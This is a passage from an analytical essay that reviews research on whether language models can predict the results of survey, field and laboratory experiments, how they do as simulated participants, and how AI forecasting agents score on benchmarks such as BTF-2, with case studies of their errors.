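where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e that of the errors. With errors of 1 point, the correlation is 0.89 when the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.45 when it is half a point. GPT-4 may have made bigger mistakes on the megastudies, or the interventions in them may have been closer together in effect.

Survey experiments are a favourable test for a language model. The treatment is usually a text, which the model can read in full. The participants also came from the United States, which has produced a large amount of the text these models learn from. Even so, Bickley reports some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

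In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychological experiments with three language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, and they also overstated the effect sizes. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as the drug's effect depends on frailty. The models were therefore worse at predicting effect modification, which people need to know about when they apply a result to a different population. Interactions are harder to detect than main effects in any study, which may explain part of the gap. The experiments came from top journals, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of many of them.

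### Field experiments

A field experiment changes something in people's ordinary lives, such as whether they get job training or a housing voucher. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested three models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. The models read a description of each experiment and chose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o, the best of them, chose correctly 75% of the time, and 78% when it first had to name the factors that should decide the answer.

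Random choice would be right 33% of the time, but a fairer comparison is probably closer to 50%. Journals mostly publish experiments that found some effect, so a model can do fairly well by always guessing a direction and never choosing "no relationship".

The 78% is an average of very uneven results. Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and almost never on 18%. Taking the model's most common answer wouldn't correct the errors on that 18%, because repeating a question only averages out random errors, and these weren't random.

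Topic and tone are little help in predicting which conclusions a model will get wrong. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, they together explain at most 8% of the variation in accuracy between conclusions. For GPT-4o with the reasoning step, they explain under 2%, which could easily be chance. These results give little support to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models do worse on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

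GPT-4o did best on papers from 2024, which came out after its training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memory didn't explain the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of those papers had probably circulated as drafts before the cut-off.

They also tested only the direction of each effect, and removed the number from conclusions such as "job training increases income by 30%". Predicting direction is too easy a test for many practical decisions. The effects at Opower's 111 sites all had the same direction, but the size of the next one was hard to predict.

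### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 405 questions about experiments in the natural sciences. Experts wrote the questions from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others ask for an answer in words or a number. The 15 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20%.

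These percentages aren't comparable with the 78% for field experiments, because recognising a real result next to altered versions is easier than working one out. In SciPredict, accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on answers in words, and lowest on numerical answers. The format may also help explain the much more favourable result in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues borrowed that study's idea of adding false versions of each result.

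The models and the experts had similar accuracy, but only the experts could tell when they were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

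When experts rate how predictable an experiment's outcome is, they are partly judging whether it depends on hidden factors. An expert who thinks that nobody could predict the outcome from the description presumably suspects that it depends on something the description leaves out. A laboratory could use the experts' ratings to decide which experiments to skip, but it couldn't use the models' ratings this way, even if the models' average score were slightly higher.

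Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge. Facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. Facts the models produced themselves often lowered accuracy, and in most cases they lowered it even when combined with the experts' facts. So the models could make some use of relevant facts but were bad at choosing them. For Hesse and Bartha, too, the hard part of judging analogies was choosing what is relevant.

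### Matching people's answers while missing the effect

People usually simulate an experiment with a language model because nobody has run the real one. They can't check the predicted effect, so they check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether passing this check means the predicted effects are right.

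Li and Ji used a finished experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experimenters had randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to none. One intervention was a message about the scientific consensus, and another was writing a letter to a future generation. The experimenters measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant working on a task that led to up to eight trees being planted. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

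They described each participant to a language model, with details such as country, age, politics and household appliances. If the person had received an intervention, they added its text. The model then had to give that person's answers. Li and Ji did this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and compared them with two ordinary regressions fitted to real answers. The average errors were:

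| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points |
| The effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

So the models' errors were 1.07 times the regressions' for individual answers but 2.10 times for effects.

The regressions had learned from real answers to the same questions, an advantage nobody has before running an experiment. But the comparison may also make the models look better than they are. Li and Ji calculated effects separately for each country, with about 80 people per intervention in each. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone puts such a measured effect off by about 3 points on average. Much of the regressions' 4.3-point error is then noise in the measured effects, which no method could predict, and the models' avoidable error is more than twice that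 of the regressions.

The two kinds of error can come apart because an effect is a difference between two averages:

error in the effect = average error with the intervention − average error without it.

Suppose an intervention raises support for a policy by 2 points. One model overestimates everyone's support by 20 points, with or without the intervention. These errors cancel when the two groups are compared, so the model predicts the effect exactly. Another model overestimates support by 3 points for people who got the intervention and underestimates it by 3 points for people who didn't. Its answers are much closer to real people's, but it predicts an effect of 8 points. A researcher who compared only the answers would choose the second model, which predicts the effect worse.

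Li and Ji chose the prompts whose simulated answers came closest to those of 5,093 people who had received no intervention, because someone predicting a new intervention would not yet know its effects. The closest match came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people, which combines nearest-neighbour prediction with a language model. This prompt lowered the error in predicting individuals' answers for all three models, but it raised the error in predicting the interventions' effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error in the effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

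That is surprising, because the six people came from the same country and had received the same intervention as the person in question, so their answers contained real information about the effect. One possible explanation is that Li and Ji measured the match by average absolute error. The guess that minimises this error is the median, which can change a lot when only a few people change their choices. Suppose that 45% of people plant all eight trees and the rest plant none, and that an intervention raises the 45% to 55%. The real effect is 10 points, but the best guess for each person is 0 without the intervention and 100 with it, which implies an effect of 100 points. The models' errors of more than 40 points for action suggest that people's choices did cluster at the extremes.

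A second prompt, based on a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, told the model to work out each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answers. It reduced the error in the predicted effects in 8 of the 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Its results on individual answers were mixed, so a researcher who looked only at those would often have rejected it.

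The second prompt may not have improved the models' understanding of behaviour. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, it was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 with the theory. The prompt that predicted the effects best therefore also overstated the link between belief and action the most, and its advantage might not hold for other topics. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, while those on action rose or fell without a clear pattern.

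Li and Ji found the same weak link between realistic answers and accurate effects in two more climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. They used three small, old models without training them further for the task, so current models may well make smaller errors. But any model can give realistic answers and still get the effect wrong, because the effect is a difference between groups' answers, and small errors in the answers can be large relative to that difference.

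In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. For completely unseen studies, the strongest model's predictions became 36% better aligned with the distribution of answers. That is a substantial improvement in predicting answers, but it doesn't establish that the model predicts effects any better. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared effects directly, which avoids this problem.

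### Forecasting world events

An experiment isolates the effect of one action, but forecasters of world events have to predict the combined outcome of everything happening at once, often with only one history to learn from.

Liptay and colleagues built a test called Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025, mostly in politics, economics, diplomacy and the courts. For each question, they saved about 10,000 web pages. An *agent*, which here means a language model that can search and read over many steps, looks through these pages and gives a probability.

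They score the forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + p(1 − p),

where p is the share of events that happened. *Calibration* error is low if events to which the agent gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Refinement* is high if the agent gives very different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

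| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

For Opus 4.6, the last term must be about 0.199, which is the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the overall frequency of events in this collection. Opus 4.6 improved on that score by about a third. Grok had the best calibration and the worst accuracy, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows much about the particular case.

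A score depends on both the model and its tools. When Liptay and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 ready-made research summaries instead of letting it search, its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. For this reason Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks results on the newer BTF-3, lists a model separately for each kind of agent software it runs in. BTF-3 has 1,907 questions, 392 of which have numerical answers.

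Running the same agent again helps a little, but many errors persist. Liptay and colleagues chose 200 questions that were difficult for an earlier model and ran Opus 4.6 on each one eight times. On 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these may have been good forecasts that missed because something unlikely happened. Others may have missed because the archive lacked the decisive fact, and the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

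The BTF-2 scores compare AI systems only with each other, not with human forecasters. All the questions also come from the same three months, so a model's rank could depend on what was in the news then.

### When a past pattern has ended

FutureSearch, the forecasting company that created both benchmarks, has published several cases in which an agent running on Opus 4.6 expected a pattern to continue after the reason for it had gone. The clearest is in *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*. The Council of the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In each of two runs, the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year. The next amendment came in March 2026.

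Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss about one in twenty of its 95% forecasts, so the miss alone is weak evidence of a mistake. The agent's notes are stronger evidence. The earlier amendments had led up to an October deadline, and the September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to meet it. The agent recorded all this and noted that there might be less need for further action, but it dismissed a pause because that "contradicts established patterns". The agent had found the deadline, so it wasn't a hidden factor, but the agent failed to use it in the forecast.

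Another forecast is harder to interpret because it has been explained in two ways. The agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election in November 2025. Turnout hadn't reached that level since 2001, but about 2.2 million people voted. FutureSearch says the agent relied too heavily on earlier elections, which had been uncompetitive. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) instead says the agent was underconfident in its own estimate. The agent had multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the usual ratio of general election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and chose a lower figure.

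Both accounts come from the same company, and they show that "too much faith in history" explains little. The ratio of 1.22 was also a pattern from the past, and following it would have given a better forecast, though it was wrong too, since turnout was about twice that of the primary. The agent had two conflicting patterns and could not tell from either which would hold.

In another case, the agent gave a precedent too little weight. It estimated an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although it had noted that the United States might sponsor a resolution for its own peace plan, as it had before. The United States did sponsor such a resolution.

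In an example from Liptay and colleagues, the agent missed a relevant event in one run and gave it little weight in another. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a recycling and waste bill without holding it, and the agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. The house approved it on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit. None of the agent's 17 searches had mentioned the summit. In a second run, the agent found out about the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%. FutureSearch's own, more accurate system gave 70% and cited the summit as a strong reason.

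These cases don't show how often the error occurs, because FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, chose them from its agent's failures. The post about broken patterns claims that the error is more common than its opposite but gives no count. The closest thing to a count is a review in which human experts examined 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One of the five kinds of error was following a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted it, but Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 were of that kind.

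The review could also have missed many instances because it didn't cover successful forecasts. Most patterns continue, so an agent that ignores a reason for change will usually be right anyway. On the other hand, Opus 4.6's calibration error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. It can't have been extremely overconfident in general, although too much confidence in some patterns could have offset too little in others. Measuring overreliance on past patterns properly would require collecting every forecast that relied on one, including the successful forecasts, and checking how often the pattern held.

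FutureSearch's system had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus 4.6 on the same 1,367 questions. Part of the improvement probably comes from combining several runs, since averaging two runs of Opus 4.6 and one each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave 0.125. Liptay and colleagues admit that the system may also fit these questions too closely.

The better system relied on the past at least as much as Opus 4.6 did. Comparisons with similar cases were among the three most prominent considerations in 38.9% of its explanations and 34.1% of Opus 4.6's. When a union of Nigerian lecturers began a two-week warning strike, Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance that a new strike would follow before the end of the year, partly because earlier warning strikes had led to longer ones. The better system gave 30%, and no new strike followed. It also cited the past, noting that the union usually gives the government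 several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas.

The systems differed more in how often they considered that they might be wrong. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, reports that possible reasons for failure were among the three most prominent considerations in 37.8% of the better system's explanations, compared with 9.5% for Opus 4.6 and even less for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking what could make a forecast fail is a sensible way to look for a factor that has changed. But FutureSearch had built its system to write out the arguments on both sides, so the figures partly reflect the layout of the explanations, and Schwarz says the habit may not be what makes the forecasts better. Telling an agent how to forecast well doesn't seem to be enough. When Liptay and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a long prompt with advice on good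 forecasting, it scored 0.131, the same as without the prompt.
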